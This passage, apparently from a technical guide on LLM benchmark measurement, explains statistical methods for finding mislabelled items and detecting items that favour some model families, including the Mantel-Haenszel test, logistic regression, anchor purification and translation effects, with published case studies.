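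| Ranking method | Wrong labels in the top 100 | Wrong labels in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two ceilings | 98% | 95% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten best models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Classifier trained on the four curve parameters | 93% | 90% |
| Low correlation with accuracy on the rest of the subset | 98% | 88% |
| Low ceiling in the free fit | 95% | 87% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80% | 73.5% |
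| Low slope in a two-parameter fit | 95% | 72.5% |

Ranking items by how many of the ten best models contradict the key finds 183 wrong labels in the top 200, compared with 190 for the full method, so an auditor who has no time to fit curves can start with this count. Ranking by low slope does well at first and then declines, probably because it begins to pick up items that are uninformative but correctly labeled.

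These percentages make all the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Land and Bikel left out ambiguous items when computing them. Of the 874 items with a positive $\Delta\ell$, 81% had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the remaining items. That 3% is roughly 550 items, so the indicator found only a little more than half of the items with these problems.

The reference labels may also be wrong, because most of them came from a language model. GPT-5.4 read each item with other models' arguments for and against the key, and decided whether the key was right. If strong models share a misconception, they will contradict a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may then judge that key wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the pool hardly changed the ranking, but this does not rule out errors that it shares with the other strong models. Land and Bikel read every item with a $\Delta\ell$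 above 0.05 themselves, except in GPQA Diamond. They confirmed many of the errors, but found that GPT-5.4 sometimes judged the key right when the answer was a matter of taste.

Three sources of error recurred in the items they read. The most common was a mechanical rule for producing labels. RM-Bench, for instance, tests whether a judge prefers substance to style by pairing a very short good answer with a long, flawed one. In one item that asked for a program, the supposedly good answer had shrunk to a sentence that repeated the task, while the "flawed" one contained working code. The method flagged 32% of the items in the hard chat section.

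Other errors were inherited from older datasets. A GSM8K problem asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the key is 150. The multiple-choice version kept the wrong key and doesn't include 240 as an option. The remaining errors came from items without a single best answer. In the MATH questions, for example, every flagged item that the authors read had two equivalent options.

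The method needs a fairly large pool of models. With 57 models, 97% of the top 100 items still had wrong labels, but the share fell to 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. The smaller pools were evenly spaced from weak to strong, so a pool of 15 similar models would probably do worse.

### Ranking items by their correlations

Truong and colleagues did not fit curves at all. If the curves of two items both rise with a single ability, and the answers are otherwise independent, the scores on the two items can't have a negative covariance:

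$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_j, y_k) = \operatorname{Cov}\big(P_j(\theta),\, P_k(\theta)\big) \ge 0$$

Truong and colleagues use the Rasch model to show that items should not correlate negatively with each other, but the same argument works for any item curves that rise with ability. An item that correlates negatively with many others must therefore violate one of the assumptions, possibly because its answer key is wrong.

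They tested three signals: the item's correlation with the total score, a standardised sum of its covariances with the other items, and its average tetrachoric correlation with them. A tetrachoric correlation assumes that each right-or-wrong score depends on whether a hidden, normally distributed quantity passes a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the hidden quantities. On 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which an earlier review had marked as invalid, all three signals identified the invalid questions faster than two simple measures of disagreement between models. Each signal missed some invalid questions that another identified.

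The researchers then ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation, using 40 to 91 models per benchmark, and had people review the top 50 in each. A native speaker read the Thai questions, two licensed medical professionals read the three medical sets, and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment read the mathematics questions. One of the creators of AIR-Bench reviewed its prompts. Reviewers of the general-knowledge questions relied on public sources such as Wikipedia. In the best case, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) had a real fault. In GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 invalid questions that the earlier review had missed.

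This expert check is more independent than GPT-5.4's labels, but 84% is the highest of nine results. That figure should also be compared with the share of faulty questions among those the method did not flag. When the team inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, 28 of them because of the grader. If those 100 are typical, about 15 of 50 randomly chosen questions would be faulty.

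Precision rose as the researchers added models, especially from different developers. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

Hardy and colleagues looked for a better correlation measure and used one they call the signed isotonic $R^2$. For each pair of items, they find the rising function of one item's scores that best predicts the other's, compute the share of variance it explains, and attach a plus or minus sign for the direction of the relationship. They then average this measure over all of an item's pairs, and the reviewer checks the items with the lowest averages first.

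They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen bad item ranks ahead of a randomly chosen good one. A random order would score 0.5.

| Statistic | High school mathematics (MMLU) | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic $R^2$ | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Mean correlation with other items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Mean tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
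| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Slope in a two-parameter fit | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

The new measure clearly beats the item-rest correlation on high school mathematics, but on the other two sets it does about as well or worse. Hardy and colleagues attribute its strength partly to capturing nonlinear relationships. That cannot be the reason when every item is scored 0 or 1, because a function of a two-valued score has only two points, and a straight line passes through both. For such items, the measure equals the squared correlation when the relationship is positive, so its advantage must come from squaring the correlations or from how it treats negative ones. The measure may be more useful for benchmarks that give partial credit.

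Even with an AUC of 0.87, a reviewer would also have to check many good items. If 88 of 997 items are bad and the scores of good and bad items follow normal curves of equal width, about 30 of the 50 items ranked most suspect will be bad. The list of known bad items comes from Truong and colleagues and the earlier review, and some items are on it only because their tetrachoric correlations drew a reviewer's attention. This favours statistics similar to the tetrachoric correlation.

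### How often flat items have wrong labels

Hofmann and colleagues provide indirect evidence that mislabelled items tend to have low slopes. Their adaptive method favours items with high Fisher information, so it tends to avoid those with low slopes. They counted mislabelled items using MMLU-Redux, whose annotators checked MMLU questions for errors. Sets of 100 items chosen by the adaptive method contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled items, compared with 0.75 in random sets.

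Hofmann and colleagues' figures suggest that very steep items almost never have wrong labels. The figures give less support to their conclusion that many items with low discrimination are mislabelled. Takayama and Shimizu estimated a zero slope for 26% of MMLU's questions. If 0.75% of all questions are mislabelled and all of those have flat curves, only about 3% of the flat questions are mislabelled. The true error rate may be several times higher, because the 0.75% includes only errors that MMLU-Redux recorded, but most flat questions would still have a correct key.

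### Errors that leave no trace

All these methods depend on strong models contradicting the key, so they miss a wrong key when strong models agree with it. Hu and colleagues found an error in MATH that came close to being missed in this way. The correct answer to the problem is 6, but a program that extracted answers from the written solutions had picked up 12, an intermediate value. Five of the six Qwen3 models matched the wrong key in at least 17 of 20 attempts. The error showed in the scores only because the 32-billion-parameter model answered 6 every time.

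Strong models may agree with a wrong key because they make the same mistake as its author or because the key was in their training data. In Land and Bikel's data, one reward model, a system trained to score other models' answers, agreed with wrong labels far more often than its peers. A pool full of such models would hide the errors.

Graders that are too lenient are also hard to detect. For one AIR-Bench prompt about digital bookkeeping, any reply that mentioned consulting a professional passed, whatever else it contained. If all models include that advice, they all pass, and the item has no curve.

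### Reviewing the flagged items

Reviewers can use a ranking to decide where to start, but they should never delete an item on the statistic alone. Land and Bikel's method flagged six GPQA Diamond questions, which they treated as sound because experts had validated them, although some may contain real errors. Weak models guessed on these questions, while strong ones converged on a plausible wrong option. The questions' designers had intended such options to mislead non-experts. Hu and colleagues' test for falls in the curve flagged between 48% and 58% of a larger GPQA set, depending on which six models they used. It flagged 4% of GSM8K with one family of models and 28% with a mixture of families. The questions were the same, so such large differences must come from the models.

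Automatic deletion also favours the models that are already ahead, because removing items they missed raises their scores whether or not the items were faulty. The remaining items will then seem to confirm the original ranking.

Reviewers need the full question, the key, several strong models' answers with their reasoning, and the grader's decision on each. Without the models' answers, they will miss most grading faults. A language model can do a first pass. In Truong and colleagues' trial on 100 GSM8K questions, OpenAI's o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision. GSM8K is easy for o1, however, and on harder material an expert has to check the model's reasoning. Mixing in some unflagged items without telling reviewers which they are is also sensible, because people who expect errors tend to find them.

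If the key is wrong, the maintainers can correct it and rescore the stored answers without running any model again. They can usually do the same after repairing a grader, but they should rescore the whole benchmark, because the fault probably affects other items. An ambiguous question needs a second accepted answer or new wording, and if the wording changes, the models have to be run again. If essential information is missing and nobody can recover it, the maintainers have to remove the item. They should also correct every copy of a faulty item. In RM-Bench, four versions of one fraction problem contained the same mistake.

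Hardy and colleagues recommend recomputing the statistics after each round of repairs and reviewing the items now at the top of the list. Repairs change the models' total scores, which can reveal further faults. Once most flagged items turn out to be sound, reviewers can read a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many errors remain. If they find three faulty items among 100, the 95% interval for the remaining error rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

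## Testing whether an item favours some models

An item with a correct key and a steep curve can still be easier for one family of models than for another family of the same ability. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that two groups have different curves for the same item. *Measurement invariance* is the absence of such differences. In the formal definition that *Position* uses, a test-taker's group must give no further information about the answers once the ability is known. For an item scored 0 or 1 and two families X and Y, this requires

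$$P(y = 1 \mid \theta, X) = P(y = 1 \mid \theta, Y)$$

at every ability $\theta$.

Two groups of models can solve an item at different rates even when the item shows no DIF. Suppose weak models solve an item 25% of the time and strong models 75% of the time, whatever their family. If family X has 60 strong models and 20 weak ones, and family Y has the reverse, X's models will solve the item 62.5% of the time and Y's 37.5%, only because X has more strong models. On HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, closed models had a mean score of 0.776 and open-weight models 0.507, but *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found no item with a significant difference between the two groups after matching them on ability.

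### Shifted curves and crossing curves

DIF is uniform when the two curves have the same slope but different difficulties, so one family is more likely to answer correctly at every ability. It is non-uniform when the slopes differ, so the size of the advantage depends on ability. Two logistic curves with different slopes always cross, and if they cross within the models' range of ability, each family has the advantage on one side of the crossing.

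For example, suppose an item has the curve of the invented item A (difficulty 0, slope 2) for family X and that of the invented item B (difficulty 0, slope 0.5) for family Y. At an ability of −1, X's models solve it 12% of the time and Y's 38%. At an ability of 1, X's models solve it 88% of the time and Y's 62%. If each family has as many models at −1 as at 1, both families solve the item half the time overall, so comparing their overall solve rates would not reveal the difference.

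### Comparing the odds of matched models

The analyst should define the groups before looking at the answers. Five model families give ten pairs to compare, and the analyst could also divide models by size, release date or licence. Someone who tries every division and reports the largest difference will find one even in noise. The HarmBench researchers fixed their groups in advance and compared only developers with at least eight models in the data, which left OpenAI (21 models) and Anthropic (11).

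The analyst next matches the models on ability, usually by their score on the other items, and drops any range of ability where one group has no models to compare. Matching is imprecise when the test is short. If family X is abler overall, low scores somewhat underestimate the ability of its models on average, and the item may seem to favour X for that reason alone. With several hundred items this error is usually small.

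The Mantel-Haenszel test compares model families' odds of success on an item within each band of scores, then pools the results. Suppose 80 models from each family attempt an item, half of them low scorers and half high scorers. The test compares the families' odds among the low scorers and among the high scorers separately, then combines the two comparisons.

| Score on the other items | X right | X wrong | Y right | Y wrong | Odds ratio |
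|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| High | 36 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 3 |

Among low scorers, the odds of success are 1 for X and 1/3 for Y. Among high scorers they are 9 and 3. The gap in solve rates narrows from 25 to 15 percentage points, but the odds ratio stays at 3, as it would for two logistic curves with the same slope. The pooled estimate is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k R_{Xk} W_{Yk} / n_k}{\sum_k W_{Xk} R_{Yk} / n_k} = \frac{(20 \times 30 + 36 \times 10)/80}{(20 \times 10 + 4 \times 30)/80} = \frac{12}{4} = 3$$

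where $R$ and $W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in band $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of models in it. The test statistic is 7.3 on one degree of freedom, for a p-value of 0.0068.

With a common slope $a$, the odds ratio converts directly into a shift in difficulty:

$$\ln \alpha = a\,(b_Y - b_X)$$

The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so an odds ratio of 3 means the item is about 1.1 units harder for family Y if $a = 1$, and about 0.55 units harder if $a = 2$.

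### How large a difference matters

With enough models, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the analyst must also measure its size. The Educational Testing Service rescales the odds ratio to $\Delta = -2.35 \ln \alpha$, which is −2.58 in the example. A negative value means that the item favours X, the reference group. As Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) explain in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, absolute values below 1 conventionally count as negligible (class A), values from 1 to 1.5 as moderate (class B) and larger ones as large (class C). The boundaries correspond to odds ratios of 1.53 and 1.89. If X's models have a 50% chance of success, Y's would have about 40% at the lower boundary, 35% at the upper one and 25% in the example.

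The full rule also accounts for uncertainty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) places an item in class C only if its value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The standard error in the example is 0.91, so the value lies 1.74 standard errors above 1. This narrowly passes a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the item belongs in class C. If each band's 40 models per family were really ten models in four near-identical versions, the standard error would double. The item would then fall out of class C, and the data would no longer rule out an odds ratio of 1.

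Benchmark items often have steep slopes, and on a steep item a small shift in difficulty counts as large (class C). Class C begins at a shift of 0.64 divided by the slope, which is only 0.28 units at Bulut's median slope of 2.3 for SWE-bench Verified. Cichrová and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the shift by the slope before applying a common boundary. This makes the classes consistent, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. An evaluator can judge that more easily from the gap in the chance of success at the abilities of the models being compared.

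### Testing for crossing curves

The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF. If an item has A's curve in one model family and B's in the other, the odds ratio is 0.22 at ability −1 and 4.5 at ability 1. With equal numbers of models at both points, the pooled estimate is exactly 1, which indicates no DIF.

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF:

$$\ln \frac{P}{1 - P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \theta + \beta_2 G + \beta_3\,\theta G$$

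Here $G$ is 0 for family X and 1 for family Y, and $\theta$ is the matching score. The analyst fits the equation without the last two terms, adds the $\beta_2$ term, and then adds the $\beta_3$ term, using a likelihood-ratio test to compare each fit with the one before it. A significant improvement from the $\beta_2$ term indicates a shift, and one from the $\beta_3$ term indicates a difference in slope.

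This regression treats the matching score as the true ability. Comparing two IRT fits avoids that assumption by estimating the abilities along with the curves. One fit gives the suspect item the same slope and difficulty in both families, and the other lets both parameters differ. A likelihood-ratio test with two degrees of freedom then compares the fits. This method needs enough models in each family to estimate a separate curve, and slope estimates are very imprecise with 30 models. The HarmBench researchers used the simpler tests because they could not be sure that separate curves for 21 and 11 models would be reliable.

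### Purifying the anchor items

An ability scale has no natural zero, so no test can distinguish a model family for which every item is one unit harder from one that is one unit less able. Differential item functioning (DIF) is therefore always measured relative to other items. To put both families on a common scale, the analyst chooses anchor items and assumes they work the same way for both. A bad choice of anchors distorts every result.

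Suppose three of ten items are one unit harder for family Y, while the other seven work the same way for both families. If the analyst uses all ten as anchors and equates their average difficulty, the mean shift of 0.3 becomes part of the estimated gap in ability. The three items then look only 0.7 units harder for Y, and the other seven look 0.3 units easier. To purify the anchors, the analyst removes the three items with the largest shifts, recomputes the scale from the remaining seven, and tests all ten again. The three items now show their true shift of 1, and the other seven show a shift of 0. With real data, the set of anchors can take several rounds to settle. The same procedure works for the Mantel-Haenszel test if the analyst leaves the flagged items out of the matching score.

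Purification relies on most items being sound. If seven of the ten items were one unit harder for Y, the mean shift would be 0.7. The three sound items would then deviate most from the mean, and the procedure would discard them. It is safer to have other evidence that the anchors work alike. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, which tests for DIF between translations, uses as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varies least across languages.

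### Correcting for many tests

A benchmark of 1,000 items without any DIF would produce about seven p-values at or below the 0.0068 in the worked example. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. For $J$ items and a limit of 5%, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05\,k/J$, and flags the first $k$ items. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, it would flag the item in the example only if it flagged at least 136 items in total.

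HarmBench set a stricter standard, aiming for at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. It simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and flagged a real item only if its statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of these maxima. But the simulated models answered independently, while models from one developer share training data and methods, so the true chance of a false alarm is probably higher than 5%.

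### Model families and near-tied rankings

Items with DIF can favour different model families, so their effects can cancel out in the total score. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested whether this happens, using public answers to MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and WinoGrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to). Each benchmark had between 1,267 and 14,042 items, answered by between 1,823 and 5,000 models. Zheng and Yang used the models' names to sort them into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

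Many of the models were variants uploaded by the same owner (a person or organisation). Zheng and Yang split the owners into two halves so that no owner's models could influence the choice of items for their own ranking. They used one half's models to find the items with little DIF, ranked the other half's models on those items, and then swapped the halves. To stop prolific owners from dominating, they allowed each owner at most five models per family in the search for DIF and one per family in the rankings.

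For each item, Zheng and Yang estimated how far each family's log-odds of success departed from what its models' abilities predicted. The item's differential item functioning (DIF) was the difference between these departures for the most and least favoured families. The predictions allowed for between 8 and 128 separate abilities. Zheng and Yang chose the number by predicting hidden answers, without using the family labels. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF within each subject and difficulty band. They weighted these items so that every subject and band counted as much as in the full benchmark.

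Any shorter test will reverse the order of some models with close scores, so they also drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulties. The table shows the results for near ties, which are pairs of models from different families and owners whose full scores differ by at most one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Excess, in points |
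|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

The overall rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse, was between 0.900 and 0.948. At 0.9, about 95% of pairs keep their order. But in four benchmarks, more near ties reversed on the low-DIF half than on any of the 1,000 random halves. On MMLU-Pro, a lead of less than one point predicted which model would lead on the low-DIF items only slightly better than chance.

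Flatter curves among the low-DIF items do not explain the reversals. When Zheng and Yang compared these items with random halves that also had similar discrimination, the excess was still 14.2 to 24.0 points. The pattern also held under nine changes to the pool of models, such as leaving out each family in turn. WinoGrande showed a significant excess only when the Mistral models were excluded.

But family DIF accounts for only part of the excess. Near-tied models from the same family but different owners also changed places more often on low-DIF items than on random items, by about 10 points in each of the four benchmarks. A difference between families cannot directly cause a reversal within one family, so choosing low-DIF items must also change the test in some other way. The extra effect for pairs from different families ranged from 6.7 points on BBH to 18.0 on MMLU-Pro. Zheng and Yang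 added this comparison after their main analysis, so it needs to be confirmed on new data.

No family gained on all the benchmarks. Moving from the full set to the low-DIF items raised the Gemma models' average score by 2.04 points on MMLU and lowered it by 0.51 on HellaSwag. A user therefore can't correct a leaderboard by adding a fixed number of points to one family's scores. When a ranking is close, a user can check whether it holds on different selections of items before treating the leader as better.

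The item differences were partly reproducible. When Zheng and Yang estimated them separately in each half of the owners, the median correlation across families ranged from 0.31 on HellaSwag to 0.59 on BBH. Of the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half, 31.5% to 38.5% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. WinoGrande's differences had a correlation of 0.47, so real DIF does not necessarily change a ranking. However, WinoGrande has only 1,267 items, so few that random halves of them already reverse a third of near ties, which makes an additional effect harder to see.

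Zheng and Yang looked for a cause of differential item functioning (DIF) by pairing 250 items with stable, high DIF with 250 similar items without it. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, labelled each item for ten features, including factual knowledge, formal rules, wordplay and negation, without being told which set it came from. No feature differed reliably between the two sets. The largest difference was in spatial or temporal reasoning, which GPT-5.5 labelled 9.6 percentage points less often in the high-DIF items, but the difference was only 0.8 points in GPT-5.4's labels.

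The labels covered broad features of the question text, so they could have missed finer differences in wording, and they could not be used to tell whether a family had been trained on the answers. Grouping models by family also makes it hard to identify causes. Models with "Qwen" in their names share an architecture and much of their training data, and they are often fine-tuned in similar ways. Any of these could explain a difference between Qwen and Llama models. Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes one of them, or one feature of the item, and keeps the rest fixed.

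### A second ability can look like DIF

Matching on one total score assumes that the benchmark measures one ability. Suppose a test has 50 mathematics questions and 50 recall questions. Every model in family X solves 40 of the mathematics questions and 20 of the recall questions, and every model in family Y does the reverse. All of them score 60, so they are matched. On a typical mathematics question, X's odds of success are 4 and Y's are 2/3, an odds ratio of 6. The mathematics questions show large DIF in favour of X, and the recall questions show equally large DIF in favour of Y, although nothing is wrong with any of the questions.

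*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), which covers 1,348 models on BBH, found different patterns of success among models with nearly equal totals, even within the same task. The mix of questions also affects the matching. *Position* points out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and only 303 chemistry questions. If a developer fine-tuned its models on law, their totals would rise, and a bias test that matches models on totals would compare them with models that are better at chemistry. The chemistry questions would then seem biased against the developer's models.

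DIF does not prove that an item is unfair. Cichrová and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a second ability and say that it may be reasonable to keep the item if the test is meant to measure that ability. A benchmark of general knowledge ought to include chemistry, for example, even if some model families are weak at it. There is less reason to keep the item if the second ability is something like guessing which answer format a grader accepts. The statistics are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

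The score used to match models can greatly change how many items are flagged. When models were matched on one overall HarmBench score, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 of the 398 items as working differently for OpenAI and Anthropic models. When the researchers scored direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text separately, only one flag remained, and the logistic test's flags fell from 17 to two. A statistical model with three abilities also predicted hidden answers clearly better than the best single-ability model, which is independent evidence that one score was too few. Copyright items differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on having memorised it as well as on willingness to refuse.

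Matching models on too few abilities produces false DIF, but matching on too many narrow scores can hide real differences. If one developer had trained its models to resist harmful requests within long scenarios, and that training worked equally well on all such items, a separate score for those items would absorb the whole effect. The HarmBench researchers therefore do not conclude that the developers' models behave alike.

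Zheng and Yang allowed for far more abilities than the HarmBench study and still found family differences, which is evidence against the idea that a few broad skills explain all DIF between families. The size of the effect depended heavily on how they estimated the abilities. Their main analysis used a fast approximation based on the correlations between answers. When they fitted a multidimensional logistic model directly, the excess fell from 28.6 to 23.1 points on MMLU-Pro, from 19.5 to 12.0 on HellaSwag, from 24.4 to 9.2 on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BBH. All four excesses were still larger than chance would produce.

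The smaller figures for MMLU and BBH are no higher than the excess of about 10 points that Zheng and Yang found within families in their main analysis. They did not repeat the within-family comparison with the direct fit, so it is unclear how much of the remaining effect on these two benchmarks comes from differences between families. The evidence for a family effect is stronger on MMLU-Pro.

They also tried to keep the required abilities constant by exchanging low-DIF items for others that draw on nearly the same mix of abilities, but few such items existed. Under a strict criterion, they could replace less than 0.3% of the low-DIF items' weight on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH. On HellaSwag they could replace 13%, and the exchange made no significant difference to the number of reversals. With a criterion twice as loose, they could replace 31% on HellaSwag, and the low-DIF items then reversed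 6.9 points more near ties than the mixed sets did. Existing items are therefore not enough to test whether the reversals would disappear if the abilities were equal. That would require new questions, written in pairs that need the same skills.

### Items that work differently for people and chatbots

The same tests can compare people with models. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, partly to help teachers see which questions students could easily answer with AI. They used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 school students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots took each test 20 times. They were an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

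The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 17 of the chemistry items and 29 of the exam items. Logistic regression flagged only ten of each, because the researchers also required a minimum improvement in the share of variation that the regression explained. That requirement is strict. In simulations by Cichrová and colleagues, a similar measure with the same cut-off classed as negligible differences that most other measures classed as moderate or large.

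On the flagged chemistry items, chatbots did better than students of equal overall ability at following rules and avoiding common misconceptions. They solved a conservation of mass question 98% of the time, compared with 48% for the students, and an oxidation and reduction question 80% of the time, compared with 37%. They did worse at interpreting diagrams and implied conditions. On one item with a simplified drawing of a solution, they scored 48%, compared with 92% for the students. These comparisons use the logistic results. The published list of Mantel-Haenszel results seems to have the directions reversed, since it counts the conservation question as a disadvantage for the chatbots.

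Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false positives by replacing the chatbots with random groups of students in 50 analyses. Logistic regression never flagged an exam item, but it flagged three chemistry items in at least eight runs. All three had item-rest correlations below 0.12 among the students, so the researchers recommend testing only items with a correlation of at least 0.2. They also concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel test was too noisy, because it flagged many items once or twice. But a test at the 5% level should flag a sound item about 2.5 times in 50 runs, so those counts are no cause for concern.

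A more serious problem is that the 120 chatbot answer sheets came from only six models, whereas the random groups consisted of different students, so the check could not show how often repeated runs of the same model produce false alarms. A better control would use the answers of six students, each copied 20 times with small random changes. Until someone runs such a control, the results describe only these six chatbots.

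The explanations for the differences are also tentative. The two chemistry experts who proposed them knew which items favoured the chatbots, and they did not examine the unflagged items. If many of those items also contain diagrams or implied conditions, these features cannot fully explain the differences. The older and newer models differed greatly in ability, and some of the newer ones may have seen the questions in training. One could test the explanation about diagrams by describing the drawing of the solution in words and checking whether the chatbots then catch up with the students.

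## Why an item favours some models: wording, answer format and training data

A statistical test can show that an item favours one family of models, but not why. Zheng and Yang found such differences, but the broad content features they checked did not explain them. To find a cause, an evaluator has to change one thing about the item or the model and keep the rest fixed. The most likely causes are the question's wording, the answer format and the models' training data.

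### Asking the same question in several ways

An unfamiliar phrase makes a question harder and moves its curve to the right. Ambiguous wording lowers the ceiling, and an accidental hint raises the floor. To isolate these effects, an evaluator writes several versions of each question with the same facts and the same answer, gives them all to the same models, and treats each version as its own item. For question $q$ in version $v$ and a model from family $F$, with all slopes set to 1,

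$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b_q - w_{qv} - f_{qF} - u_{qvF}$$

Here $b_q$ is the question's general difficulty and $w_{qv}$ is the difficulty that the version adds for all models. The term $f_{qF}$ is the question's extra difficulty for family $F$ in any wording. The term $u_{qvF}$ is the extra difficulty that this wording causes for that family, and it is the only term that measures whether wording favours some models.

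Suppose two model families, X and Y, have 60 models each, matched on ability. With the original wording, 45 of X's models and 30 of Y's answer the question correctly. After rewording, X still has 45 correct, but Y has 42. The gap between the families' log-odds shrinks from 1.10 to 0.25, so the original wording caused most of the gap. If rewording had helped both families equally, the original wording would only have made the question harder for everyone.

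Each model should attempt each version several times, because a model that samples its answers at random will sometimes give different answers to the same wording. The versions also have to differ only in wording, which is hard to achieve. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit in which language models check multiple-choice questions against 19 writing rules from education research. In the paper, three language models tried to repair the writing faults in questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

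Balepur and colleagues also ran ten models on 12 multiple-choice datasets. In all 11 datasets that allowed the comparison, the models did worse on items that broke two or more rules, with an average accuracy of 75% on these items and 83% on the others. Dropping those items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Wording probably explains only part of this change in ranking. Random samples of the same size also moved each of these two models one place in the same direction. In addition, Gemini models judged 12 of the 19 rules, so the remaining items may be ones that are easy for Gemini models to interpret.

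Badly written items also had higher average discrimination than the rest. Strong models may be better at working out what an unclear question means, which would make the curves of poorly worded items steeper. Ten models are too few to estimate individual slopes well, but the result suggests that a steep slope does not prove an item is well worded.

### Translation as a change of wording

Translation changes all the wording of a question but should leave the problem the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026) treats each translation as a separate item. The researchers tested 102 models on MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages, and 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

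They fitted a Rasch model to each language and used anchor items to put the difficulties on the English scale. An item shows DIF here if translation changed its difficulty by a different amount than it changed the difficulty of the anchor items. On MGSM, 48.3% of the tested items showed significant DIF relative to English, and the average shift in difficulty was 1.14 units. On MMLU, the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 units. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of success by roughly 22 percentage points for a model whose ability equalled the item's difficulty.

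The MMLU average depends heavily on Swahili, where 69% of the items showed DIF, compared with 21% to 27% in the other five languages. The order of item difficulty was more consistent across languages in science subjects than in other subjects, yet STEM subjects had the highest rate of DIF (45.1%, compared with 23.5% in the humanities). These results can both hold if the science items differ widely in difficulty, because an item's difficulty can then change a lot without changing its rank much.

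Slopes were much less stable across languages than difficulties. On MGSM, the average rank correlation between two languages was about 0.5 for difficulty and 0.10 for slope. Noise in the estimates is not the main reason the slope correlation is so low. When the researchers fitted the same language separately on two halves of the models, the slopes correlated at 0.61, and correcting for that much noise would raise the 0.10 only to about 0.14. An item with a steep slope in English may therefore be a poor choice for a test in Telugu.

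The study tested the same models in every language and did not compare model families, so it measures how much a new wording shifts an item for models in general ($w$), not whether the wording favours a family ($u$). Such shifts could also affect the results of *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which compares models' cultural knowledge across languages. It gives each question the same difficulty in every translation and attributes the remaining differences to the models' ability in each language. Shifts in opposite directions may cancel out over many questions. But if translation into one language made most questions harder, the models would wrongly seem less able in that language.

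### Errors in the translations

Some of the DIF probably comes from translation errors, since the cross-language study did not check the translations. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found many such errors in MGSM. For example, an English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version asks how many are. The scoring program also misread numbers such as the French "2.000", which it read as two instead of two thousand because French may use a full stop where English uses a comma.

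Before any corrections, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Reading the numbers correctly raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by 8. With both changes, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French. In German, only correcting the questions changed the score.

The procedure for correcting the questions exaggerates how much the gap closes. Peter and colleagues retranslated questions that most strong models had failed, and kept retranslating or rewording them until models could solve them. This would also remove questions that were correctly translated but harder in the other language. Weaker models' scores are a fairer measure of the gap, and some of these models still scored much lower in other languages than in English. GPT OSS 20B, for instance, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili on the corrected set.

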